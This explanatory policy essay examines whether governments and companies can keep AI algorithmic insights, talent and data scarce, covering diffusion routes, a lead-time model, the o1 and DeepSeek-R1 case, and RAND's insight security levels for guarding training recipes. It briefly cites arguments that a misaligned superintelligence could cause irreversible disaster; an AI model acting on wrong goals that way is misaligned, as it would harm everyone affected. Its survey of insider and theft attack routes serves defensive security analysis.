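# Can policy keep AI talent, know-how and data scarce?

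## What the barriers are and how knowledge gets past them

Building an advanced AI system takes computing power, data, algorithms, and people who know how to combine them. Each is a barrier, because a government or company that lacks any one of them cannot build the system. States that want to influence who builds the most powerful AI have mainly restricted computing power, by controlling exports of specialized chips. Companies have maintained most of the other barriers for commercial reasons, for example by keeping training methods secret or paying researchers enough to stay. But the computing power needed for any given level of AI performance falls every year, so limiting who can reach that level depends increasingly on the other barriers.

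### What goes into an AI system

Data, algorithms and compute (computing power) are known as the "AI triad". Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, add people as the input behind all three. Developers use compute to train and run models. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Developers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Data is the material the model learns from. Algorithms cover the model's design and training method.

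The word "algorithms" is too broad for discussing secrecy. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organization RAND, uses "algorithmic insight" for a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. Examples include the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), ways of cleaning training data, and inexpensive adjustments that make a finished model more useful. A better way of curating a dataset counts as an insight, but the raw dataset does not.

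People's contribution is harder to measure, but the transformer gives some idea of it. Sastry and colleagues point out that its inventors worked with roughly as much data and compute as others already had.

### Why falling compute needs matter

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test set, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two causes of this drop. Chips deliver more operations per dollar each year, and better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. Performance is *p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)), where *H*(*i*) is the number of operations that an investment of *i* dollars buys and *A* converts operations into performance. Both *H* and *A* improve over time.

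As training gets cheaper, more actors can afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A fixed budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead as well. Cheaper training therefore gives small developers the capabilities the leaders had some time ago, but does not by itself let them catch up. The spread of those older capabilities is a worry only if they are dangerous.

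How fast this happens is uncertain. For the algorithmic part alone, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times less compute per year, and the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is about six. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post reviewing the published estimates, gives a best guess of about ten, with an 80% interval from two to fifty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 16 or 60 from the same data, depending on the averaging method. If a training run needs 10,000 chips today, the same result would need about 370 chips after three years of threefold annual reductions, or ten chips if the reductions were tenfold.

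These figures may not measure a steady flow of new ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gain it models for 2017–2023 to the move to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more at larger scale. If this is right, small developers gain less than the headline rate suggests, and there are fewer valuable secrets than one might think. But the result relies on small experiments and extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI's post suggests that most of the gain may instead have come from better data, including text generated by other models. If so, data is at least as important a barrier as algorithms.

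Talent and data can limit AI research as well as compute. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, surveyed more than four hundred AI researchers, and more of them named talent than compute as the main factor limiting which projects they took on. They also cited a lack of data more often than a lack of compute as a reason to reject a project. Most respondents were not training the largest models, and the heaviest users of compute were more concerned about having enough of it. Still, relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

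### The case for keeping the barriers, and the case against

The main safety argument for scarcity is that every developer able to build a sufficiently capable AI system adds another chance of disaster. Some researchers think that such a system, if it had the wrong goals, could cause irreversible harm on a disastrous scale. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this case for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If each developer has an independent 2% chance of causing such a disaster (a number chosen only for illustration), the combined risk is about 6% with three developers and about 33% with twenty.

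The arithmetic rests on unsafe assumptions. Developers who copy one another's methods may share the same flaw, so the chances are not independent. The 2% can also change. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, lists racing as a separate danger because it leaves less room for caution. Two developers who are racing might therefore be riskier than five who take their time. The agenda also gives a reason to care about the number of developers even if the multiplication is wrong, which is that a pause becomes harder to arrange as more actors become able to do frontier development.

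Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputes part of the premise. In a reply that a commenter quotes under the LessWrong post, he grants that there may be a critical try but expects people to learn a great deal from experiments before it. If he is right, each developer's chance of failure falls with practice, and it matters a lot whether developers can learn from one another. Strong secrecy would make that harder.

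Barnett argues for acting early because preventing a model's training is far easier than containing the model afterwards. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a cluster of just a few, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. But a limit on training compute stops working if algorithms keep improving, so Barnett thinks governments that wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months would also need some limits on research.

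The objections to keeping knowledge scarce are serious. Sastry and colleagues, who favor governing AI through chips, list the concentration of power among the risks of doing so, and this worry applies at least as strongly to controlling knowledge. Whoever is inside the barrier gains economic and political power over everyone outside it. States on the outside have noticed this. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes China's ambassador to the United Nations accusing a developed country of building "exclusive small clubs". Scarcity also holds back benefits. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that spreading a technique for better medical reasoning has very different implications from spreading one that makes weapons easier to develop, but many insights improve AI for good and bad uses alike. They say it is highly contested whether to spread or control these general insights,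 and they don't take a position.

Outside scientists cannot test a claim about an AI system if they do not know how its makers built it. Barnett says the leaders of AI companies reached their positions partly because they believed in the upside of advanced AI. He is warning about lobbying against restraint, but their belief is also a reason not to let them be the only people who understand the technology.

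### Two different aims

People who want to keep AI knowledge scarce often have one of two goals, and measures that serve one may do little for the other.

One aim is to hold back a single well-funded rival state, which for the United States usually means China. Success is measured by how many months the rival stays behind. Such a rival has engineers, intelligence services and chips, though perhaps fewer chips than it wants. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and talent to carry it out, and a large state has all three. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models came close to leading American ones in early 2025, is the standard example of know-how making up for hardware. It reported $5.6 million in compute costs for its final training run, excluding earlier research. Analysts put its total hardware spending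 at well over $500 million, so its example hardly shows that a handful of people can do the same.

The other aim is to keep the number of capable actors small, whoever they are. Even a criminal group or a start-up can coax a secret out of a careless employee. But such actors have less money and skill than a state, so secrecy that would not stop a state may still stop many of them. A short delay does them little harm, though, if the method then appears in a public paper. The dangerous knowledge is also different for this aim. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out techniques applied after training and at the time of use, because small teams can cheaply apply them to models that anyone can download.

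The aims can conflict. A government trying to stay ahead of one rival may want many strong companies at home, each with access to the best methods, which increases the number of actors who have them.

### Knowledge on paper and knowledge in the hands

A barrier has to contain two kinds of knowledge, explicit and tacit. Explicit knowledge can be written down or said so that a competent reader can use it. For example, the rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of its training data fits in a sentence, and a team that reads it can apply it to its next model. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and can't pass on through a written description. An engineer who has overseen many large training runs may look at a drifting error curve and know whether to wait, restart or change a setting, but would struggle to write instructions that let a newcomer do the same.

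Unwritten knowledge is still explicit rather than tacit if someone who has it could explain it in conversation. Experts at a RAND workshop made this point about the transformer's core mechanism, which is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that an insight's value has no strong link to how easy it is to guard.

### How knowledge gets out

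Any number of laboratories can use an idea or a dataset at once without its original owner losing it, whereas a chip can serve only one laboratory at a time and its owner can switch it off. Sastry and colleagues call this the "copy problem": once someone has downloaded a paper, they can easily share it, even if the original disappears. They give the example of RSA, an encryption algorithm that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. They also worry that only law-abiding people would follow rules against sharing. Tacit knowledge is a partial exception, since it spreads only as fast as experienced people can work beside others.

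There are five main routes out.

**Publication** is the widest route past the barriers. Researchers voluntarily release papers, code and whole models. Abiri reports that 65.7% of the foundation models (large general-purpose models) released in 2023 were open-source, up from 44.4% the year before. Barnett notes that leading companies still publish work on training a model across scattered groups of chips, a technique that would make limits on large data centers easier to get around.

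**People moving** between employers or countries take both kinds of knowledge with them, and tacit knowledge hardly spreads any other way. A survey that Abiri cites found that a third of AI-skilled workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs in the previous year. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law can forbid a departing researcher to share a specific secret, but they do not cover the general skill that made the researcher worth hiring.

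**Theft** covers hacking, bribed or planted insiders, and eavesdropping. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 methods of attack. The experts they consulted rated those aimed at people as highly feasible for every attacker, from amateurs to top intelligence services, so computer security alone is a poor defense. Abiri gives the example of a 2023 breach at OpenAI that exposed details of its internal AI development.

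**Inference from a released product** needs no access to the company. Outsiders can work out part of a model's design by studying its answers, speed and test scores. Some insights become obvious on release. For example, once the public could use models that reason at length before answering, everyone knew that the approach worked. A subtle training trick may stay hidden. Rivals can also train their own model on the product's answers, a practice called distillation, which copies some of the ability without revealing the method.

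**Independent rediscovery** happens when another team, often reading the same papers, has the same idea. Security measures can't stop it, because nothing leaves the first laboratory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some innovations give an advantage, or lead time, of weeks and others perhaps of years. A government can slow rediscovery only by limiting the other team's research or the resources it works with. Barnett adds that AI systems able to do research themselves would make limits on human researchers much less effective.

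### Three tests for any barrier

Three questions apply to every lever that a government or company might pull.

The first is **feasibility**, or whether the government or company can put the measure in place and enforce it with its existing powers and at a price it will pay. This depends on the opponent, since a measure that can be enforced against a start-up may be impossible to enforce against a foreign intelligence service.

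**Durability** is how long the barrier holds, considering all five routes and not just the one it blocks. Whether anyone can rebuild the barrier after a failure also matters. Barnett classes lax monitoring of chips as reversible and continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since people can't be made to forget a method.

The last test is the **harm to open science**, meaning what researchers outside the barrier lose in papers, data, colleagues, and the means to check a company's claims. A measure can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, a company can easily stop publishing, but if a rival finds the same method a month later, the company has gained only a month's lead, and outside scientists may still be waiting for the paper.

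## How long a withheld idea stays an advantage

Security measures, secrecy laws and limits on hiring can keep an idea from a rival only until the rival works it out without help. Their value therefore depends on how long an algorithmic insight would stay an advantage if nobody stole it or gave it away.

### A simple model of lead time

Suppose a company has an insight, decides not to publish it, and faces one rival. The rival can get the insight through a leak (which here covers theft and departing employees), by inference from the company's products, or by rediscovering it. Suppose also that each of these happens at random, at a constant average rate per year, and that none of them affects the others. The rival needs only one of them to happen, so the rates add up:

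mean lead time in years = 1 / (leak rate + inference rate + rediscovery rate)

If each route has a rate of one a year, the total is three a year and the mean lead is a third of a year, or four months. Perfect security would stop only the leaks, because the rival could still study the company's products and do its own research. The total would fall to two a year and the mean lead would rise to six months.

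Now suppose AI tools triple the rate of rediscovery. The total rate rises to five a year and the mean lead falls to 2.4 months. Stopping every leak would lengthen the lead to three months, a gain of about eighteen days, compared with two months before.

These rates are invented for illustration, and the conclusion depends on how much of the total comes from leaks. If leaks had a rate of four a year and the other two routes each had a rate of one every two years, the mean lead would again be 2.4 months, but perfect security would extend it to a year. Someone who knows only that a lead lasted 2.4 months can't tell which case applies. Individual leads also vary widely by chance. With a total rate of three a year, half of all leads end within 2.8 months, while about one in twenty lasts more than a year.

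### Where the assumptions fail

The rates vary. Competitors cannot infer an insight from a product before its release, so a company that uses the insight internally for a year risks only leaks and rediscovery during that year. Rediscovery probably becomes more likely with time, as other researchers publish work that leads up to the same idea.

The routes also affect one another. Once a product shows that a new method works, rivals assign more people to finding it. A departing employee might keep every confidential detail secret and still mention which approaches failed, which could save a rival months of experiments.

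With more than one rival, how long the advantage lasts depends on which rivals matter. Suppose ten rivals work independently and each would need four months on average to get the insight. On average, the first gets it after about twelve days and the last after almost a year. A government that wants to stay ahead of one particular state should look at that state's four months. If it wants few actors to have the capability, both the twelve days and the year matter, because they mark when rivals start to get the insight and when all ten have it.

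An insight can also lose its value while it is still secret. Brown (2026), in *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on*, describes a Texas dispute between two self-driving truck companies that reached an appeals court in September 2026. CreateAI had spent heavily on methods for labeling road images by hand, which it needed to train its convolutional neural networks, an older type of image-recognition system. It accused Bot Auto, founded by CreateAI's former chief executive, of taking its technology. But Bot Auto used a transformer, which needed far less hand labeling, and the court accepted evidence that CreateAI's labeling conventions were of little use to it. Brown warns against reading too much into the decision, because the court was reviewing a judge's refusal to grant a temporary injunction, had other grounds for its ruling, and did not hold that obsolescence destroys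 a trade secret.

Obsolescence adds a fourth rate to the model. At a rate of one a year, it shortens the basic lead from four months to three, and the lead without leaks from six months to four. But a secret that becomes obsolete has not spread to anyone, so a government that cares only about who has the method may not mind.

### What a lead is worth in compute

A rival that lacks an insight can often make up for it with more compute. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, a rival *t* years behind on algorithms needs *g* to the power *t* times as much compute for the same result. A rival six months behind therefore needs about 1.7 times as much compute if efficiency grows threefold each year, and about 2.4 times as much if it grows sixfold.

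| Situation | Mean lead | Worth in compute at 3× a year | Worth in compute at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three routes at one a year | 4 months | 1.4× | 1.8× |
| No leaks | 6 months | 1.7× | 2.4× |
| Rediscovery three times as fast | 2.4 months | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| Rediscovery three times as fast, no leaks | 3 months | 1.3× | 1.6× |

The conflicting estimates range from twofold to sixtyfold growth a year, so a six-month lead could be worth anywhere from 1.4 to 7.7 times the compute. The calculation also assumes that the rival is six months behind on everything. A company with one good secret and otherwise public methods has a smaller advantage than the table shows.

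Whether such a gap grows depends on how much of the progress everyone shares. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer that spends a fixed amount on training compute with a frontier developer whose spending grows exponentially. Better hardware and algorithms help both equally. After *t* years, the fixed spender's effective compute has grown by a factor of (*g*ₐ × *g*ₕ)ᵗ, where *g*ₐ and *g*ₕ are the yearly growth factors from algorithms and hardware. The frontier developer's has grown by a factor of (*g*ᵢ × *g*ₐ × *g*ₕ)ᵗ, where *g*ᵢ is the yearly growth factor of its spending.

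The gap in performance may stop growing even though the gap in compute grows forever. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the performance gap shrinks to zero on any measure with a maximum, such as a fixed test on which both developers eventually approach 100%. On a measure without a maximum, and under a technical condition on the growth curve, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Many useful measures grow faster than that, including the length of the tasks a model can finish. Reliability counted in nines (99%, 99.9% and so on) does too, because under one standard scaling law halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. A programmer who wants one-hour jobs done correctly will therefore stop noticing the difference between the two developers' models, while one who wants to hand over ever longer jobs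 will always prefer the frontier developer's.

Fogelson and colleagues assume that everyone gets algorithmic progress at once, but it is easy to add secrecy to their model. If outsiders get every improvement six months late, the frontier developer's effective compute is larger by a constant factor, which is 1.7 if algorithmic efficiency triples every year. The advantage from faster spending growth compounds instead. After five years, a developer that triples its spending every year has 243 times the compute of one whose spending stays fixed, and six months of secrecy raises the effective gap to about 420 times. The constant factor doesn't change whether performance converges in the long run. Secrecy could change that only if some insights never got out, because permanently proprietary progress would compound as spending does.

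### GPT-3 and the time it takes to build

In the simple model, a rival benefits from an insight as soon as it learns of it. In practice, that can take much longer, as it did with GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020. OpenAI withheld the weights but explained the main method, so rivals mostly didn't need a leak, but they still took a long time to catch up. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies of nine models, the AI company DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. Nobody completed a deliberate replication of GPT-3, or released a model as good for others to use, until Meta did both with OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper.

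*Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) concluded that the main obstacle to building models like GPT-3 was access to compute, followed by finding people with the right expertise. Until Meta's release, organizations mostly arrived at such models by making small changes to existing methods, and none of them released the result. DeepMind did not publish its work on Gopher until a year after it had the model, and Cottier thought it likely that delays in publishing GPT-3 and Gopher slowed others significantly. He did not expect the pattern to hold for later state-of-the-art models.

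A lead is the time until a rival learns of the insight plus the time the rival needs to put it to work. If a rival learns of it after four months and then needs seven to build, the lead is eleven months. Perfect security would make it thirteen, the same two-month gain as before, but those two months are now a much smaller share of the total. Most of the lead comes from the rival's lack of chips and experienced people.

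### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Four years later, a rival that already had a trained team and a good model needed much less time. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good answers, and it published charts showing that scores rose with more training and more time to think. It did not explain the training method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. In the paper, R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1.

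The delay of a little over four months matches the mean lead in the simple model when every route has a rate of one a year. One case can't confirm the rates, but the dates offer some information about the routes. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. DeepSeek may have needed o1 mainly as evidence that this kind of training works at scale. It may also have gained from distillation, as OpenAI later alleged.

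OpenAI's lead was probably longer than four months. In November 2023 Reuters reported on an internal OpenAI project called Q*, which some staff saw as a breakthrough because it could solve school-level mathematics problems. If o1 grew out of that project, OpenAI was ahead for at least fourteen months. Rivals had no product to study for the first ten of those months, and o1's release then ended most of the lead.

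Models with similar test scores aren't necessarily similar products, either. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up*, write that no one used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but benchmark scores don't show how useful a model is for such work. They think this had changed by the summer of 2026, when open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made the AI company Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

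### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, gives a rough check across many releases. Epoch AI measures this lag on its Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI earlier estimated the lag at three months and seven points.

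This lag is only a rough measure of how long a secret lasts. Open developers often have less compute, which lengthens the lag even without secrecy. Distillation shortens it. The lag is also measured from a model's release, although the company may have used the method internally for much longer.

Other measurements suggest that four months is too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones that developers cannot train on and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from private testers running open Chinese models through hosting services that serve degraded versions. If Epoch AI's index has the same bias, the true lag is closer to seven or eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists similar lags on two narrower measures. In October 2026 the best open model was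 six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, and open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

The size of the lag also depends on how it is measured. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares each open model with the first closed model to reach the same score. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index compiled by the analysis firm Artificial Analysis, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. By this measure GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, but it was also nine points behind the best closed model, which had already reached 60. We can't tell from either figure how long open developers would take to gain those nine points.

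The same caution applies to the figures Abiri uses to argue that no AI lead lasts. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, which fits the story of R1. But if a measure has a ceiling, the percentage gap narrows as both sides approach it, even if the trailing side stays just as many months behind.

The lag also seems to differ by field. In the newsletter Interconnects, the author bets that open models are no closer to the frontier than before and that the index makes them look closer. He expects them to stay close behind in coding, where developers can learn from public code and automatically check whether a program works. Outsiders need fewer of the leader's secrets where they have good data and an easy way to test for success.

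More secrecy does not seem to have given any one company a lasting lead. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, from the AI safety organization FAR.AI, describes how the core of model training used to be public, while companies now keep new architectures and later-stage training methods to themselves. Outsiders don't know how large the leading models are. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic still kept overtaking one another throughout 2025. They might have been finding the same things independently, or hiring one another's staff, or each might have had different secrets of about equal value. Protecting secrets better would have changed much only if hiring was the main cause.

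### Rediscovery and skill in nuclear weapons design

AI companies publish, hire from one another and sell their products, so we can't tell from their record how fast outsiders would rediscover a secret without that help. The closest thing to a test is the Nth Country Experiment, begun in 1964 by the Livermore laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government. The laboratory asked three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from unclassified sources. They chose an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium, although a simpler type existed. After about two and a half years, and about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory considered credible.

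This is good evidence that classification alone does not stop capable people from finding a design. It is weaker evidence about a real outsider, because the physicists could get reliable answers without building or exploding anything. When they wanted to test something, they described the experiment and weapons staff calculated what would have happened. The physicists knew from the start that the problem had a solution, as any outsider has known since 1945.

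Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists who interviewed American weapons designers, put more weight on skill. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argue that designers rely on judgment acquired through practice and from experienced colleagues. If states stopped designing and testing weapons for long enough, much of this judgment would disappear along with the people who had it, and a later generation would have to reinvent some of it. The early history of copying fits their view. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but Soviet scientists did not test a near copy until August 1949. Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and did not test it until October 1952, even though it had scientists who had worked on the original.

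The Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943 and tested its first bomb in July 1945, so neither copy was faster than the original. But much of the delay came from making plutonium, which takes reactors and chemical plants however good the designers are. The nuclear record therefore supports the view that a few clever people can probably rediscover a guarded AI idea within a few years, but that a rival with the idea may still be slow to use it if it lacks the materials and experience.

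Tacit knowledge probably delays imitators for less time in AI than it did in weapons design. An AI engineer can learn from many small training runs in a week, whereas weapons designers had to wait for rare and expensive test explosions. Experienced engineers can also change employers far more easily than weapons designers could change countries. Skill at running the largest training runs is an exception, because only a few companies can afford the practice.

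### When AI does the rediscovering

In 2026 some people began to argue that AI systems would undermine secrecy by finding results unaided. Joshua Achiam, an AI researcher and former chief futurist at OpenAI, said in a talk published on 13 November that confidentiality would protect technology less well than it has so far. *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない*, a Japanese business column reposted by HeadTopics about the limits of hiding technology in the AI era, reports his remark and explains the reasoning. If AI can do the research, a competitor can develop the same technology without stealing the secret. According to the column, AI systems have already reached some unpublished scientific findings on their own.

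Such cases are hard to verify because an unpublished finding may have reached the AI system through a conference talk, a draft on someone's website, or a user who typed it into a chat. In the model, that would count as a leak, which better security could have prevented.

Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that a mere rumor that someone is working on an open problem can now set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it before that person finishes. Tao worries that mathematicians will stop sharing promising research directions, which would reverse a very old tradition.

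The simple model treats leaks and rediscovery separately, so it omits rumors, which don't contain the idea but can help rivals rediscover it. Suppose a company has an unreleased insight that rivals would rediscover on their own at a rate of one every two years, giving it a mean lead of two years. Suppose also that rumors about the subject get out at a rate of two a year, and that rivals who have heard one find the answer with AI at a rate of three a year. The first rumor or unaided discovery then comes after 0.4 years on average. There is an 80% chance that the rumor comes first, and the search after it takes a third of a year on average. The mean lead falls to eight months, although nobody has leaked the method. Under these assumptions, keeping the subject of the research quiet could triple the lead, while guarding the details of the method does little.

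It is unclear how far this carries over from mathematics to AI development. Mathematicians can often check a proof with little effort, but researchers have to train models to test a new training method, and some methods show their value only at large scale. A rival with capable AI systems but few chips might therefore collect many promising ideas without learning which ones work. Its rate of rediscovery would then rise by much less than the threefold increase in the example.

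The leading company can also use AI for its own research. If AI triples the speed of everything, including leaks, inference, rediscovery and the growth of algorithmic efficiency, a four-month lead shrinks to forty days but contains as much progress as before. If efficiency was growing threefold a year before the speedup, the lead is still worth 1.4 times the compute. The lead loses value if AI speeds up copying more than new discovery, and gains value if the leader keeps its best AI systems for its own researchers while rivals use weaker ones.

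## Information security for algorithmic insights inside AI companies

An AI company can try to keep its staff, computers and suppliers from leaking an idea, though it can't stop another team from having the same one. RAND's first security standard for AI companies, published in 2024, covered model weights. Many measures that protect weights do little to protect the methods used to produce them.

### Why a method is harder to guard than a model

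The weights of a leading model fill such a large file that a thief needs time and a fast connection to copy them. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop, Dean (2025) estimates that stealing them would require copying about two terabytes a month. He assumes that the most valuable methods a company develops in a month fit into about ten kilobytes of text, and he counts the loss of one kilobyte, a longish paragraph, as a successful theft. Dean puts the difference in size between the two thefts at a factor of about a million, although his own figures give a factor of two billion.

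Model weights are easier to protect because the files are large. From its second level up, RAND's security standard for weights requires companies to keep them only on servers, not laptops. Companies can also cap how fast data leaves those servers, and Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun doing this. But even a cap that made stealing a model take years would not noticeably delay a paragraph describing an algorithmic insight.

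Methods also turn up in more places. A new training technique may sit in code on developers' machines, in design documents, in chat channels and in slides for executives, as well as in the memory of everyone who worked on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that determine how exposed an insight is:

- its size and complexity
- how many people need it for their work
- where it is kept
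- whether outsiders can detect it from the finished product

A trick that takes three sentences to explain is harder to protect than a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, because anyone can memorize the trick. The same insight often exists in several forms, such as code and the memory of the researcher who wrote it, so securing the code doesn't help if a rival can get the researcher to talk.

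They add that an attacker's interest in an insight also depends on how well it transfers to other models and how long it stays useful. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, while stolen weights give the thief a single model that is ready to run.

### How RAND studied the problem

The RAND report, published in July 2026, is the most detailed public attempt to work out what protecting algorithmic insights would take. Its main evidence came from twenty experts, ten of whom attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 while the other ten sent written assessments. The team also held eight 45-minute interviews. Before the workshop, participants judged how feasible each method of attack was and how well a defender could counter it. The team turned these judgments into scores for attackers and defenders, then adjusted the proposed security levels where the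 two were out of balance.

The 44 methods fall into nine categories. Four cover familiar kinds of hacking: running unauthorized code, misusing real credentials, breaking access controls, and bypassing them. The other five are attacks on weaknesses in AI software, spying through human sources, surveillance and other access to networks or data, physical access to equipment, and attacks through suppliers. Of the 44 methods, 38 come from the 2024 report on weights and six are new. Most of the new ones involve people talking or watching, such as a former employee revealing what they remember or a stranger reading a screen.

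The workshop participants worried most about human sources. These include people whom an attacker bribes, blackmails or plants as job candidates, but participants stressed employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference or over a drink. They also judged that a single amateur with $1,000 could succeed in several ways, including through exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These methods rely on the defender's mistakes, so the attacker doesn't need much skill.

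### Five attackers and five levels of protection

The RAND team defined five classes of attacker by the people, time and money they have, and matched each class with an insight security level (ISL). The levels are cumulative, so a company at ISL4 also does everything the lower levels require.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Ordinary security such as multifactor login and encryption; software that detects intruders |
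| ISL2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Sharing only with teams that need to know; security training; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicate, industrial spy or disloyal employee | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but better access | Formal classification; compartments with codewords; no personal devices or removable drives; monitoring of staff behavior |
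| ISL4 | State intelligence agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Separate encryption for each compartment; networks cut off from the internet; travel limits; review of publications |
| ISL5 | Top-priority operation by one of the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Cleared staff; no remote work; isolated facilities; possibly housing on site |

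Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that a company at any of the first four levels would probably stop most or all attacks of the matching class, but they say only that someone could plausibly claim ISL5 would stop most attacks of its class. They estimate that each of the strongest states can run more than a hundred standard operations a year. In one of their examples, a training recipe saves hundreds of millions of dollars in compute, so a $10 million operation to steal it would be a good investment even if most such operations failed.

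A government that mainly wants to keep a method away from criminals and small companies may get most of what it wants from ISL3, which defense contractors and firms in regulated industries already manage. Keeping the method from a rival state takes ISL4 or ISL5. RAND's team thinks that reaching these levels would change how a company works, could take years of preparation and might be impossible without government help.

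### One training recipe at each level

The main tool at the higher levels is compartmentalization, which means splitting secret work so that each person knows only what their job requires. The RAND report illustrates it with an imaginary company that has found a recipe for training models with far less compute than its competitors use. Dr. Chen, a researcher who chooses the company's training data, needs to know how well the recipe works with different mixes of data.

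At a company with no protection, an employee asks a colleague for a recipe. The colleague pastes all of it into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1, the company encrypts and logs the exchange, but the recipe can still be opened by any employee who can log in, or by an attacker with one stolen password.

At ISL2, Dr. Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how the results vary with the data. She never gets the recipe, because she doesn't need it, but only good habits enforce this restriction.

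At ISL3 the company classifies the recipe and gives the training team's compartment a codeword. Staff sign a confidentiality agreement for each compartment they enter, and they can't use their own devices for research. Someone from the training team writes the summary and sends it through a monitored channel, which raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything. A spy who tries to collect material from many compartments sets off a series of these alerts.

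At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer. Each copy carries a hidden mark that identifies its recipient, and the operating system tracks any document that Dr. Chen derives from the summary. The company may plant slightly altered versions of its recipes to find out who leaks them. Staff now also face restrictions outside the office. They need approval for foreign travel, and must report relationships that could expose them to pressure and submit papers and blog posts that touch on sensitive work for review. They can log in remotely only from approved, fixed locations.

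At ISL5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who are cleared to see who is asking but not the technical content, and two people carry the answer on a storage device to a handover point. Staff need a government clearance or its equivalent, work in only one compartment, and may have to live on site.

On-site housing makes more sense for protecting a secret in someone's head than for protecting a file, because the only way to control where that secret goes is to control where the person goes.

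RAND's example suits compartmentalization unusually well because the recipe is long and Dr. Chen can work with a summary. An informative summary of a compact insight, such as the transformer's core mechanism, would give the insight away. Even in this example, a rival might pay a lot to learn which data makes training cheaper. Compartmentalization therefore protects complicated engineering better than simple ideas.

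### Where the experts disagreed

The experts agreed on compartmentalization, on the danger from insiders, and on most of ISL1 and ISL2. They disagreed about physical protection. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals were worth the money, while most from the intelligence community thought them essential for defending against states.

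The measures that would slow research were the most controversial. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, those who wanted strong security mostly accepted that it would be expensive, and those who stressed the expense mostly accepted that the threat was real. They disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense, which security expertise can't settle.

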